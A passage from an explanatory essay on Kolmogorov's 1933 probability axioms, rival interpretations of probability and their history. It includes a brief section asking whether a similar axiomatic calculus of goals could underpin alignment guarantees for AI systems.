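# Kolmogorov's axioms for probability, the dispute over what probability is, and whether goals could get a similar calculus

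## What axioms fix and what an interpretation adds

In 1933 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a short list of axioms for probability, and nearly all mathematicians still work from them. Philosophers and statisticians disagree, however, about what a probability is. Some take it to be a feature of the physical world, others a relation between evidence and a claim, and others a person's degree of belief.

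Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now want a mathematical treatment of goals, because an AI system's safety depends partly on what it is trying to do. People disagree about what a goal is at least as much as about what probability is. Whether the example of probability should encourage these researchers depends on exactly what Kolmogorov's axioms settled.

An axiom is a statement that a theory accepts without proof. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of his book, wrote that everything after the axioms must rest on them alone, whatever the terms ordinarily mean. He compared this with how David Hilbert treated points and lines in geometry. Axioms and the theorems that follow from them make up a calculus. An interpretation is an account of what the symbols of a calculus stand for. In probability, the disputed symbol is P.

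### One throw of a die

Take a single throw of a six-sided die. The possible outcomes form the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is any collection of these outcomes, so that "even" is {2, 4, 6} and "less than 4" is {1, 2, 3}. There are 64 events in all, including the full set, which must happen, and the empty set, which cannot. The function P assigns a number to each event. The outcomes, the events and P together form a probability space if P obeys three rules: no event has a negative number, the full set has the number 1, and when two events share no outcome, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their two numbers. (Kolmogorov's full list also has conditions on the collection of events and a rule for infinite cases.)

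The third rule, finite additivity, constrains probabilities the most. Setting the maximum at 1 is largely a convention, and 100 would do as well, but having a maximum distinguishes probability from length and volume, which in general have none.

Suppose now that each face has probability 1/6. By the third rule the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/2. The probability of a number that is odd or less than 4 takes more care. Each of those two events has probability 1/2, but their sum is 1, which would leave nothing for a throw of 4 or 6. The rule does not apply to them directly, because they share the outcomes 1 and 3. It does apply after a division of the combined event into parts that do not overlap: {1, 3}, {5} and {2}, with probabilities 2/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The total is 4/6. The same reasoning works for any two events A and B, and gives a theorem:

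P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For the die, this is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6.

The figure of 1/6 for each face does not follow from the three axioms. A loaded die with probability 1/2 for the six and 1/10 for each other face obeys them just as well, because these numbers are not negative and add up to 1. For this die, the theorem gives 3/10 + 3/10 − 2/10 = 4/10 for "odd or less than 4". As Kolmogorov stated, any assignment of non-negative numbers to a finite set of outcomes gives a probability space if the numbers add up to 1. The axioms therefore also allow a die that always lands on six.

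The axioms therefore constrain how probabilities fit together but leave every value open except those of the full set, which is 1, and the empty set, which is 0. For a die roll, they rule out giving "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.6 each but allow 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the die is like. Kolmogorov noted that his system was in this sense incomplete, since different problems call for different probability spaces. This incompleteness is useful, because axioms that implied 1/6 for every face could not describe a loaded die.

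The axioms also leave open what P measures, and specifying more numbers would not settle it. If a cheese is cut into six numbered pieces, P can be the share of the total weight in any group of pieces. No share is negative, the whole cheese has a share of 1, and the shares of two groups with no piece in common add up. Every theorem that follows from Kolmogorov's axioms for six outcomes is therefore true of the cheese. For example, if the pieces weigh the same, those with numbers that are odd or less than 4 make up 4/6 of the weight. Shares of a total length also satisfy the axioms.

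The axioms do not settle what probability is, because other quantities satisfy them too. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a set of course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, uses length as an example. A share of length satisfies the axioms, but nobody who wonders what probability is wants to hear about lengths. The notes give this example in answer to the view that probability is whatever satisfies the axioms, just as the points and lines of Euclidean geometry are whatever satisfies Hilbert's. Kolmogorov himself held that every abstract theory has an unlimited number of concrete interpretations, some in fields that have nothing to do with chance. This is not a flaw in the mathematics, but it leaves the philosophical question open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), mass and length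 are not probabilities because they do not play the right role in our thinking.

### Three readings of a forecast

An ordinary statement of probability, such as "there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", makes that role clearer. People disagree even about which event this statement describes. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what it meant. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meaning that meteorologists intend, that rain will fall on 30% of days like tomorrow. In the other four cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. Several people thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

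A forecaster can clear up that confusion by defining the event as, for example, at least 0.2 millimetres of rain at a given place tomorrow. That still leaves open what the 30% measures, and there are at least three answers.

On one interpretation, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Today's pressure readings and satellite images support, to degree 0.3, the claim that it will rain, and they would do so even if nobody had drawn that conclusion. A forecaster who looked at the same data and announced a probability of 0.8 would have misjudged the evidence.

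The number can also be a credence, a degree of belief. The forecaster is 30% confident of rain, and she might show it by paying up to 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains. The statement is then about her belief, so a colleague who is 50% confident does not contradict her, although one of the two may be the better forecaster.

The number can also describe the weather itself. On this reading, the atmosphere is in a state that has a 0.3 chance of producing rain, regardless of what anyone knows or believes. The standard example of such a physical chance is the decay of a radium atom. The atom had some probability of decaying within a year long before there were physicists to estimate it.

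These three concepts are related. Most people think a reasonable person's confidence should follow the evidence, and should match the physical chance when she knows it. Some philosophers hold that one of the three is basic and the others reduce to it, and some deny that all three make sense. But the three can have different values in a single case. Suppose a coin is bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time, and you know it is bent but not which way. The physical chance of heads is 0.6. Your evidence favours neither side, so on one traditional view it supports heads to degree 0.5. You feel lucky, and your credence in heads is 0.7. The SIUE notes make a similar point with a loaded coin, for which the answer of one half is correct to someone who thinks of probability in terms of knowledge but nonsense to someone who thinks of it as a fact about the coin.

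All three assignments satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms as long as tails gets the remaining probability. The axioms cannot show that any of them is wrong, or that only one deserves to be called a probability. This is why people who disagree completely about what P is can do the same calculations. Gigerenzer and colleagues found, for example, that meteorologists do not always agree on how to define the probability of rain, and that some definitions refer to a single event and others to betting. Meteorologists score forecasts more consistently, by the share of days on which rain fell.

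### Tests for an interpretation

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three criteria that are the usual starting point for deciding what an interpretation should do besides satisfy the axioms. They appear in his 1960s book *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*. Hitchcock wrote in his *Introductory Essay* (2019) to the anniversary edition that the book taught a generation of students and researchers about the subject.

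Salmon's first criterion, admissibility, requires the axioms, and therefore the theorems, to be true when their symbols are given the meanings the interpretation assigns. Ascertainability requires a way to find out the probabilities, at least in principle. Applicability requires probability to be useful, which Salmon explained with Bishop Butler's saying that probability is "the very guide of life".

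The cheese passes the first two tests, since its shares add up and can be measured with scales. It fails the third, applicability, because a heavier piece of cheese gives nobody a reason to expect anything. Applicability is therefore the most important test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into several demands. An interpretation should explain why more probable events generally happen more often, why a rational person is more confident of them, and how probabilities enter into decisions. It should also make sense of the probabilities in physics and help to separate good from bad inferences that go beyond the evidence. No single interpretation has to meet every demand. Accounts based on physical chance are naturally better suited to explaining frequencies and physics, while those based on credence are better suited to explaining decisions, which is partly why the dispute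 has lasted.

Several leading interpretations fail the criterion of admissibility, though it looks like the easy one to meet. Some violate countable additivity, the addition rule for an infinite sequence of events, yet philosophers still count them as interpretations of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that Salmon's own axioms were inconsistent as he stated them. He wrote probabilities as relations between classes, and one of his axioms gave probability 1 whenever every member of the first class belonged to the second. An empty class has no members, so all of them trivially belong both to any class B and to its complement. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the addition rule gives a probability of 2 for B or its complement, although no probability can exceed 1. Requiring the first class to be nonempty fixes the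 problem. The error did not undermine Salmon's discussion of the interpretations, which suggests that the exact form of the axioms was not what mattered most in it.

Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, rejected the idea that every interpretation must satisfy one common calculus. In his view, each approach has its own subject matter, whose structure determines which calculus is appropriate. If he is right, the agreement on Kolmogorov's axioms is only an agreement among mathematicians about a useful structure, and we would still need to show that this structure fits each concept of probability.

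The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve the same purposes, fruitful in further theory and, other things being equal, simple. It need not cover the same cases. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them, because the narrower concept was more useful. A vague concept can have several good explications, and none of them is the correct one. Carnap thought "probability" covered two concepts, each of which needed its own explication: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an outcome in the long run.

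Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from imprecise ordinary language and disappear when the language improves. This is more plausible for some problems than for others. If people had a practical reason to care about the old concept, they will want to know whether that reason applies to the new one.

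### A calculus of goals and an alignment guarantee

"Goal" is a vague concept of this kind, and much of the theory of AI safety relies on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. The alignment problem is to make sure that such agents want what we want them to want. These descriptions are not exact enough to calculate with. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine asks his colleagues for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure which goals and beliefs an AI system has, if it has any. He wants both because a good goal is not enough for safety. A drone that aims only to deliver a pizza will still put it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the address.

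A calculus of goals would be a system of axioms, with their theorems, for statements about what an agent aims at and how strongly. One axiom might require that an agent which favours outcome A over B, and B over C, also favours A over C. As with the die, such axioms would constrain how an agent's goals fit together without implying that it has any particular goal. They could also leave open what a goal is. People could accept the same theorems whether they took the symbols to stand for a state inside the machine, a pattern in its behaviour, or just a description that helps an observer to predict it.

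An alignment guarantee is a proof, or a bound with a number in it, that an AI system will act as the people who specified it intend, under stated conditions. The idea comes from work on safety more generally. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research programmes that aim at systems which are certain to meet their specification, or which meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what this would take. There must be a specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system always meets the specification, relative to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In the second case the guarantee has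 roughly this form:

P(the system violates the specification, given the world model) ≤ ε

where ε is some small number, such as one in a million.

Such a guarantee is stronger than a good record in tests. A self-driving car that drives a million miles without failing probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A guarantee has conditions too. A proof that the drone only ever lands at what its world model marks as an address doesn't protect anyone if the model marks a highway as an address. The specification can also fail to capture what its writers intended, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the central difficulties of AI safety, so an alignment guarantee has to cover the intention as well as the text.

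Anyone who hopes to do for goals what Kolmogorov did for probability faces two questions. Could a calculus of goals become as widely accepted as his axioms while people still disagree about what goals are? If so, would it be enough to give alignment guarantees for AI systems?

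## Probability before 1933: equal cases, paradoxes and rival axioms

Mathematicians calculated with probabilities for nearly two hundred years before anyone gave the subject axioms. They used the classical definition, which appeared in Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) and Abraham De Moivre's *The Doctrine of Chances* (1718). It defines the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which the event happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. For an even number on a die, this gives 3/6.

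De Moivre derived two rules from the definition by counting, as Shafer and Vovk (2018), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, recount. (*Grundbegriffe* is short for the German title of Kolmogorov's book.) Suppose there are n equally likely cases, of which a favour event A and b favour event B. If A and B cannot both happen, no case counts twice, so a + b cases favour "A or B":

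(a + b)/n = a/n + b/n

This is the addition rule, which the axioms call finite additivity. For the multiplication rule, let c be the number of cases that favour both A and B. Then

c/n = a/n × c/a

The first factor is the probability of A. The second is the probability of B if A happens, which is the share of B among the cases in which A happens. For the die, the probability of an even number below 4 is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, because half the numbers are even and one of the three even numbers is below 4.

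These proofs were still standard in the leading textbooks around 1900, including those of Henri Poincaré in France and Andrei Markov in Russia. British statisticians thought the classical theory relied too much on reasoning in advance of experience. Two American textbooks of the 1920s derived the same rules from long-run frequencies instead of from equal cases. People therefore agreed on how to calculate probabilities long before 1933, but they already disagreed about why the calculations were right.

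### The trouble with equal cases

The obvious objection to the classical definition is that it is circular, since "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable". The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote of "equally possible" cases, which he explained as cases about which we are equally uncertain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, being equally uncertain about several cases seems to mean giving them equal probability.

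The principle of indifference was supposed to avoid the circle. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what we know, if we know of no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes, a critic of the principle, named it in 1921. It works well if you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors, and so give each door a probability of 1/3. It works less well when you must judge whether your evidence is balanced, because the most natural definition of balanced evidence is evidence that makes the alternatives equally probable. The classical definition also has difficulty with a coin that is known to land heads 60% of the time, because it is hard to identify ten equally likely cases of which six give heads.

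Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, published a worse problem in an 1889 textbook. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

If each end of the chord is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the chord's first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner.

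But one can also choose a direction for the chord and then its distance from the centre, with all distances up to the radius equally likely. Chords nearer the centre are longer, and the triangle's sides are half a radius from it, so the probability that the chord is longer than a side is now 1/2.

A third method is to choose the chord's midpoint, with every point inside the circle equally likely. The chord is longer than a side of the triangle if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. These midpoints fill a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area of the original, so the probability is 1/4.

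Nothing in the question favours one method over the others, so the principle of indifference supports all three answers. All three methods satisfy the addition and multiplication rules, so those rules do not help to choose between them. One can reasonably reply that the question has no answer until someone specifies what drawing a chord "at random" means, but then indifference alone did not supply the equal cases. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later tried to save the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem have the same probabilities. This helps when only one assignment meets the requirement, which is not always the case.

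In a similar case from physics, experiment shows which cases are equally likely, something nobody could have worked out from the principle of indifference. Suppose that two particles can each be in one of two states. If we keep track of which particle is which, there are four cases, and in two of them the particles share a state, so the probability of sharing is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three cases, and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that photons follow the second way of counting, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first, which might have seemed the most natural.

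The classical theory could resolve some of Bertrand's other paradoxes. In one, a box contains two gold medals, a second contains two silver ones, and a third contains one of each, with each medal in its own drawer. You choose a box at random, open one drawer and find gold. Only two boxes are now possible, so the probability that you have the mixed box seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Poincaré replied that the equal cases are the six drawers. Three of them contain gold and only one of these is in the mixed box, so the probability is still 1/3. The classical theory gives the right answer here if the cases are detailed enough to include what you learn.

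### From a small probability to a prediction

Even when everybody agrees on the equal cases, it is unclear what a probability of 1/2 implies about what will happen. Bernoulli proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, an event's frequency (the share of trials in which it happens) will very probably be close to its probability. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the probability that the share of heads falls outside 47% to 53% is about two in a billion. But this is another statement about probability, so to predict that the share will fall inside that range, we must also assume that something so improbable will not happen.

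Bernoulli made this assumption and called the result "moral certainty". In 1843 Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, argued that only this assumption gives the mathematical theory empirical meaning. He compared such improbable events to a heavy cone balancing on its point, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. Cournot's principle, a name writers began to use after the Second World War, is that an event of very small probability, named in advance, will not happen on a single trial. It is a bridge principle, a statement outside the mathematics that connects a calculus with what people can observe.

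The principle rules out an improbable event only if someone named it in advance. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, yet one of these sequences happens whenever somebody tosses a coin 100 times.

In the early twentieth century, the principle's main supporters were French mathematicians, among them Émile Borel, Jacques Hadamard and Paul Lévy. Lévy held that it was the only link between probability and reality. The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov defended a weaker form, that very improbable events happen very rarely in repeated trials. This form implies only that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. Shafer and Vovk point out that estimating a probability from one particular series of trials requires the strong form, because anyone making the estimate has to assume that this series is not an exception.

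Most German writers rejected the principle. The philosopher Johannes von Kries thought it was plainly mistaken, and Emanuel Czuber objected in his textbook that an event can still happen however small its probability is. This is true, and no theorem determines how small a probability must be to count as negligible. Borel later suggested thresholds of one in a million for human affairs and 1 in 10⁵⁰ for the whole cosmos, but these are judgements about what we can ignore. Shafer and Vovk think the dispute was partly verbal, since both sides acted as if such events would not happen. But Cournot wanted a definite prediction, because without one experience could not contradict the theory.

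### Hilbert's problem and Borel's infinite series

Hilbert presented a famous list of open problems for mathematicians at a congress in Paris in 1900. The sixth was to find axioms, on the model of geometry, for the parts of physics in which mathematics already played a large role, especially probability and mechanics. The English logician George Boole had argued for axioms of probability in 1854, but Hilbert's call was the one people answered. Hilbert counted probability as part of physics, and as an example of what he wanted, he cited Georg Bohlmann, who had presented the addition and multiplication rules as axioms in lectures on life insurance.

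The first answers stayed close to the classical theory. Rudolf Laemmel, in a 1904 Zürich dissertation, treated the addition and multiplication rules as axioms, but he stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and did not explain independence. Ugo Broggi, in a 1907 dissertation under Hilbert, used only two axioms, that an event certain to happen has probability 1 and that the addition rule holds. He then defined probability as a ratio, as was traditional, and checked that it satisfied his axioms.

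In 1909, Borel extended the addition rule to infinite sequences of events, an extension called countable additivity. For example, the first head in a series of coin tosses comes on toss 2, 4, 6 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. These add up to 1/3, the probability that the first head comes on an even-numbered toss. Borel used such methods to argue that in an endless series of tosses, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem does not cover this claim, because it concerns long but finite series, and no finite number of tosses can settle whether the share converges.

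Borel was reluctant to assume countable additivity in general. He saw nothing absurd in infinitely many zero probabilities adding up to more than zero. In a lottery where every whole number has the same chance of winning, for example, each number must have probability 0, since any positive value would soon take the total above 1, yet some number wins. Countable additivity rules out this lottery because a sum of zeros is zero, but finite additivity allows it. The lottery is therefore a counterexample to Broggi's claim that countable additivity follows from finite additivity.

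Borel's proof had gaps, which others closed using measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume that Borel had helped to found. Any number between 0 and 1 can be written in binary as an endless string of zeros and ones, which can stand for tails and heads. The probability of a set of strings is then the length of the corresponding set of points. In 1923 the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus gave axioms for endless series of two equally likely outcomes and proved that the resulting theory has the same structure as the theory of length.

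### Comparisons and sequences

Two other mathematicians tried to find a new starting point. Sergei Bernstein published his axioms in a 1917 Russian essay, which Sheynin translated into English in *Probability and Statistics* (2004). Bernstein complained that the classical definition contains a hidden premise that is essentially the addition rule. Anyone who defines probability by the number of favourable cases has already assumed that only their number matters.

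Bernstein stated the premise openly, as an axiom about comparisons. Suppose that A is as likely as A₁ and B is as likely as B₁, that A and B cannot both happen, and that A₁ and B₁ cannot both happen. Then "A or B" is as likely as "A₁ or B₁". On a die, for example, if 1 is as likely as 3 and 2 is as likely as 5, then "1 or 2" is as likely as "3 or 5". By repeating this argument, Bernstein showed that the probability of an event made up of m out of n equally likely cases depends only on m/n, so m/n itself can serve as the probability. Under a second axiom, once A occurs, the new probability of any particular way for A to occur depends only on its old probability and that of A. From this he obtained the multiplication rule. He therefore derived numerical probabilities from judgements of "equally likely", which he regarded as basically subjective. He thought these judgements become objective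 when enough people agree or when experience sufficiently confirms Cournot's principle.

Richard von Mises, an Austrian applied mathematician, started in 1919 from frequencies. His basic concept was the Kollektiv, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions:

1. The relative frequency of each outcome converges to a fixed number as we look at longer and longer initial segments of the sequence. This number is the outcome's probability.
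2. The relative frequency converges to the same number in every infinite subsequence that someone selects without knowledge of the future. The decision to include the next outcome may depend on the outcomes so far, but not on that outcome or any later one.

A sequence that alternates heads and tails forever meets the first condition, with a probability of 1/2 for heads. It fails the second, because a gambler who bets on heads only after tails will always win. Von Mises's second condition excludes any sequence in which a gambler could improve the odds by choosing when to bet.

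The addition rule follows easily, because the share of throws that give 1 or 2 is the share that give 1 plus the share that give 2. But von Mises's axioms are about frequencies, so a person who thinks probability is a degree of belief has no reason to accept them as a foundation. The leading mathematicians of the time were mostly hostile or indifferent. In the 1930s Jean Ville showed that the two conditions do not exclude every successful gambling system.

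### Slutsky's valences

The Russian economist and statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed in 1922 to take the word "probability" out of the mathematics. Markov had claimed to make probability purely mathematical, but he had kept equally likely cases, and Slutsky thought these still depended on a subjective judgement. Slutsky began instead by assigning numbers, which he called "valences", to cases, equal or not. If someone divides a case with valence α into smaller cases, their valences must add up to α.

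For example, we can give the whole set of outcomes of a die roll the valence 1 and divide it into 0.6 for even and 0.4 for odd. We can then divide the 0.6 into 0.1 for a two, 0.2 for a four and 0.3 for a six. The valence of "two or four" is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the valence of a two relative to the even numbers is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. The addition and multiplication rules hold, although no two of the even faces are equally likely and we haven't said what the numbers measure.

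Slutsky thought this calculus was as abstract as group theory, the branch of algebra that studies any operation that obeys a few rules, such as adding numbers or rotating a square. Probability was just one interpretation of it. He listed three interpretations: the classical ratio of equal cases, frequencies in finite series of observations, and the limits of frequencies in infinite series. He did not believe these limits could replace probability. The first thousand tosses can have any frequency without changing the limit, and independent trials must also be irregular, which convergence does not guarantee.

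Slutsky's answer to Hilbert requires less agreement than the others, because a supporter of any of his interpretations can use his theorems. To accept von Mises's axioms as a foundation, one has to accept his view of probability, and Broggi still defined probability as a ratio. But Slutsky's calculus alone has no connection with experience. He had accepted this in a 1916 review, which appears in English in Slutsky (2010), *Collected Statistical Papers*. There he described the mathematics as "purely abstract castles of combinations in the air", and wrote that connecting it with real events requires leaving the calculus and studying causes in the world.

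Kolmogorov later credited Slutsky with the first correct account of the purely mathematical side of probability. Shafer and Vovk believe that Slutsky inspired a short programme that Kolmogorov dated January 1927 and published in 1929. In it, a function M assigns non-negative numbers, which Kolmogorov called measures, to some of the subsets of a given set. Take two subsets with no element in common, together with their union. If M has a value for any two of these three sets, it also has a value for the third, and the measure of the union is the sum of the measures of the two subsets.

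Kolmogorov took his examples from mathematics rather than from games or statistics. They included volume and the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to the set. The even numbers have density 1/2. Each single number has density 0, but all of them together have density 1, so density violates countable additivity, as a fair lottery over the whole numbers would. Kolmogorov therefore did not require countable additivity in general, but he recommended it for probability because arguments about events such as the convergence of an infinite series seemed to need it.

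According to Shafer and Vovk, this sketch already contained the mathematical core of the 1933 book. Kolmogorov later said that it lacked only the general treatment of conditional probability and the theory of infinitely many combined trials. In 1927, however, he still treated probability as one application of a general theory of measure, whereas in the book he called the abstract theory itself "probability".

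## Kolmogorov's book of 1933: the axioms and their link to experience

Kolmogorov was 29 when he began his 62-page book in the autumn of 1932, and a German publisher brought it out the following year. It was an exposition rather than a report of new research. In the preface, he wrote that some mathematicians had treated probability as a kind of measure for some time, but that nobody had presented the whole system without needless complications. He credited the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet with the step that made this possible, a theory of measure and integration that does not depend on geometry. As Shafer and Vovk recount in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), Fréchet said in 1937 that all the elements had been available since Borel's work of 1909. In Fréchet's view, Kolmogorov's achievement was to collect them and take responsibility for claiming that they were enough.

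### The six axioms

The system starts from a set Ω of possible outcomes and a collection F of subsets of Ω, which are the events. (Kolmogorov wrote E where mathematicians now write Ω.) In the numbering of the German original, the axioms are:

- **I.** F is a field of sets. This means that if A and B are in F, then so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
- **II.** F contains Ω.
- **III.** Each event A in F has a non-negative real number P(A), its probability.
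- **IV.** P(Ω) = 1.
- **V.** If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B), where A ∪ B is the event "A or B".
- **VI.** If each event in the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next one, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0 as n grows.

Axioms III to V are the three rules from the die example. Axioms I and II concern the collection of events, which need not include every subset of Ω. Someone who will learn only whether a die shows an even number can work with a field of four events: "even", "odd", the full set and the empty set.

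Kolmogorov proved that the first five axioms are consistent by giving an example that satisfies all of them. The example has only one possible outcome, so the full set has probability 1 and the empty set has probability 0.

Axiom VI, the axiom of continuity, matters only when there are infinitely many events. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the first head and count the tosses. The event "more than n tosses" has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each of these events contains the next, and no whole number is larger than every n, so Axiom VI requires their probabilities to approach 0, which they do. In the fair lottery over all the whole numbers, the event "the winning number is larger than n" has probability 1 for every n. The lottery therefore violates Axiom VI, though it satisfies the other five.

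If F is finite, Axiom VI follows from the others. A shrinking sequence of events must then eventually stop changing, and since no outcome belongs to all the events, every event from that point on is the empty set, which has probability 0.

In general, given the first five axioms, Axiom VI is equivalent to countable additivity. To prove this, suppose first that Axiom VI holds. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be events that do not overlap, and suppose that their union A is also an event. Let Rₙ be what is left of A after we remove the first n of them. By Axiom V,

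P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ)

Each Rₙ contains the next one. No outcome belongs to all of them, because an outcome in A₁₀, for example, is missing from R₁₀ onwards. By Axiom VI, P(Rₙ) approaches 0, so P(A) is the sum of the infinite series P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, which is countable additivity.

For the converse, suppose that countable additivity holds and that B₁, B₂, B₃, … is a shrinking sequence of events with no outcome common to all. Let Dₙ be the part of Bₙ that is not in Bₙ₊₁. These parts do not overlap. Every outcome in Bₙ drops out of the sequence sooner or later, so Bₙ consists of Dₙ, Dₙ₊₁ and all the later parts. Therefore

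P(Bₙ) = P(Dₙ) + P(Dₙ₊₁) + P(Dₙ₊₂) + …

For n = 1, this series has the finite sum P(B₁). For larger n, it is the same series without its first n − 1 terms. Since the tail of a convergent series approaches 0, the sum approaches 0 as n increases, which is Axiom VI.

A few years earlier, Fréchet had argued about countable additivity with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who rejected it. Kolmogorov did not join the argument. He wrote that it is "almost impossible to elucidate" the empirical meaning of Axiom VI, because any process we can observe gives only finitely many events. Infinite probability spaces are idealised models of such processes. He said he limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy Axiom VI, since this had proved useful in many kinds of research.

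He was equally frank that some events in infinite models generally correspond to nothing in the outside world. In an endless series of coin tosses, the events that depend on finitely many tosses form a field. The event "the share of heads converges to one half" is not in this field. Kolmogorov proved that P can always be extended, in exactly one way, to a larger field in which any infinite sequence of events has a union, and this larger field contains the convergence event. He called the added events "ideal events" and thought it safe to reason with them. The extension leaves the probabilities of the original events unchanged, so using ideal events in a calculation cannot change the probability of something we can observe.

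### Infinitely many variables

The preface lists the few points where the book goes beyond what specialists already knew. One of them concerns random variables. A random variable, such as the temperature at noon, is a function that gives each outcome a number, and "the variable is less than a" must be an event for every number a. Some problems in physics involve infinitely many random variables at once, such as the position of a particle at every moment. It was not obvious how to construct a probability function for all of them together.

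Kolmogorov showed that we can define probabilities for an infinite family of variables by specifying them for every finite group of those variables, as long as the groups agree with each other. If the variables are daily temperatures, the probabilities for Monday and Tuesday must be the same whether we specify them directly or take them from the probabilities for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and ignore Wednesday. A probability function then exists for the whole family that satisfies all six axioms and matches the probabilities for every finite group.

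Percy Daniell, an English mathematician working in Texas, had proved almost the same theorem in 1919. Kolmogorov may not have known this when he wrote the book. Shafer and Vovk point out that Daniell was not thinking about probability, whereas Kolmogorov used the theorem to show that his axioms could cover the problems probability theorists cared about. They did not cover all of these problems, because the construction gives too few events for a particle that moves in continuous time. It leaves out the event "the particle's path has no jumps", for example, so the probability of that event is undefined. Mathematicians needed some decades to develop general methods for such cases.

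### Conditional probability inside the mathematics

Kolmogorov thought the most important novelty was his treatment of conditional probability. For an event A with positive probability, he defined the conditional probability of B given A as a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the multiplication rule. Kolmogorov gave this familiar formula a new role. Suppose an urn contains three white balls and two black ones, and we draw two balls without putting the first back. An eighteenth-century mathematician would find the conditional probability by looking at the urn after a white ball had gone and seeing that two of the remaining four balls were white. The probability of drawing two white balls was then 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. In Kolmogorov's system, we start with the probabilities of all the combined results and calculate conditional probabilities from them. Shafer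 and Vovk regard this as a substantial philosophical shift.

The general version of the definition begins with an experiment that gives partial information about the outcome. Kolmogorov represented such an experiment by a partition, a division of Ω into cells that do not overlap. The experiment shows which cell the outcome is in. For a die, one partition has the two cells "odd" and "even". Relative to this partition, the conditional probability of a number below 4 is a function with the value 2/3 on "odd" and 1/3 on "even". The average of the two values is 1/2, the unconditional probability of a number below 4.

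If a partition has infinitely many cells, each cell may have probability 0, and the ratio becomes 0/0. Kolmogorov avoided the ratio by using the property of averages. He defined the conditional probability of B as any function that meets two conditions. It must have a single value on each cell, and its average over C must equal P(B | C) for every event C that consists of whole cells and has positive probability. The Polish mathematician Otton Nikodym had recently proved a theorem which guarantees that such a function exists and that any two such functions are equal except on an event of probability 0. We can therefore change the value on one cell of probability 0 to anything, and the function will still satisfy the definition.

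### The great circle

One of Bertrand's paradoxes shows why it matters to specify the partition. He asked how likely two random points on a sphere are to be less than a sixth of a degree apart, and found two answers, one over 400 times the other. The same difficulty arises with simpler numbers. Suppose we choose a point on a globe at random, so that equal areas have equal probabilities, and learn that it is on a certain meridian. What is the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator?

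A meridian covers 180 degrees from pole to pole, and 60 of these degrees are within 30 degrees of the equator. If every position along the meridian is equally likely, the probability of being in that range is 60/180, or 1/3.

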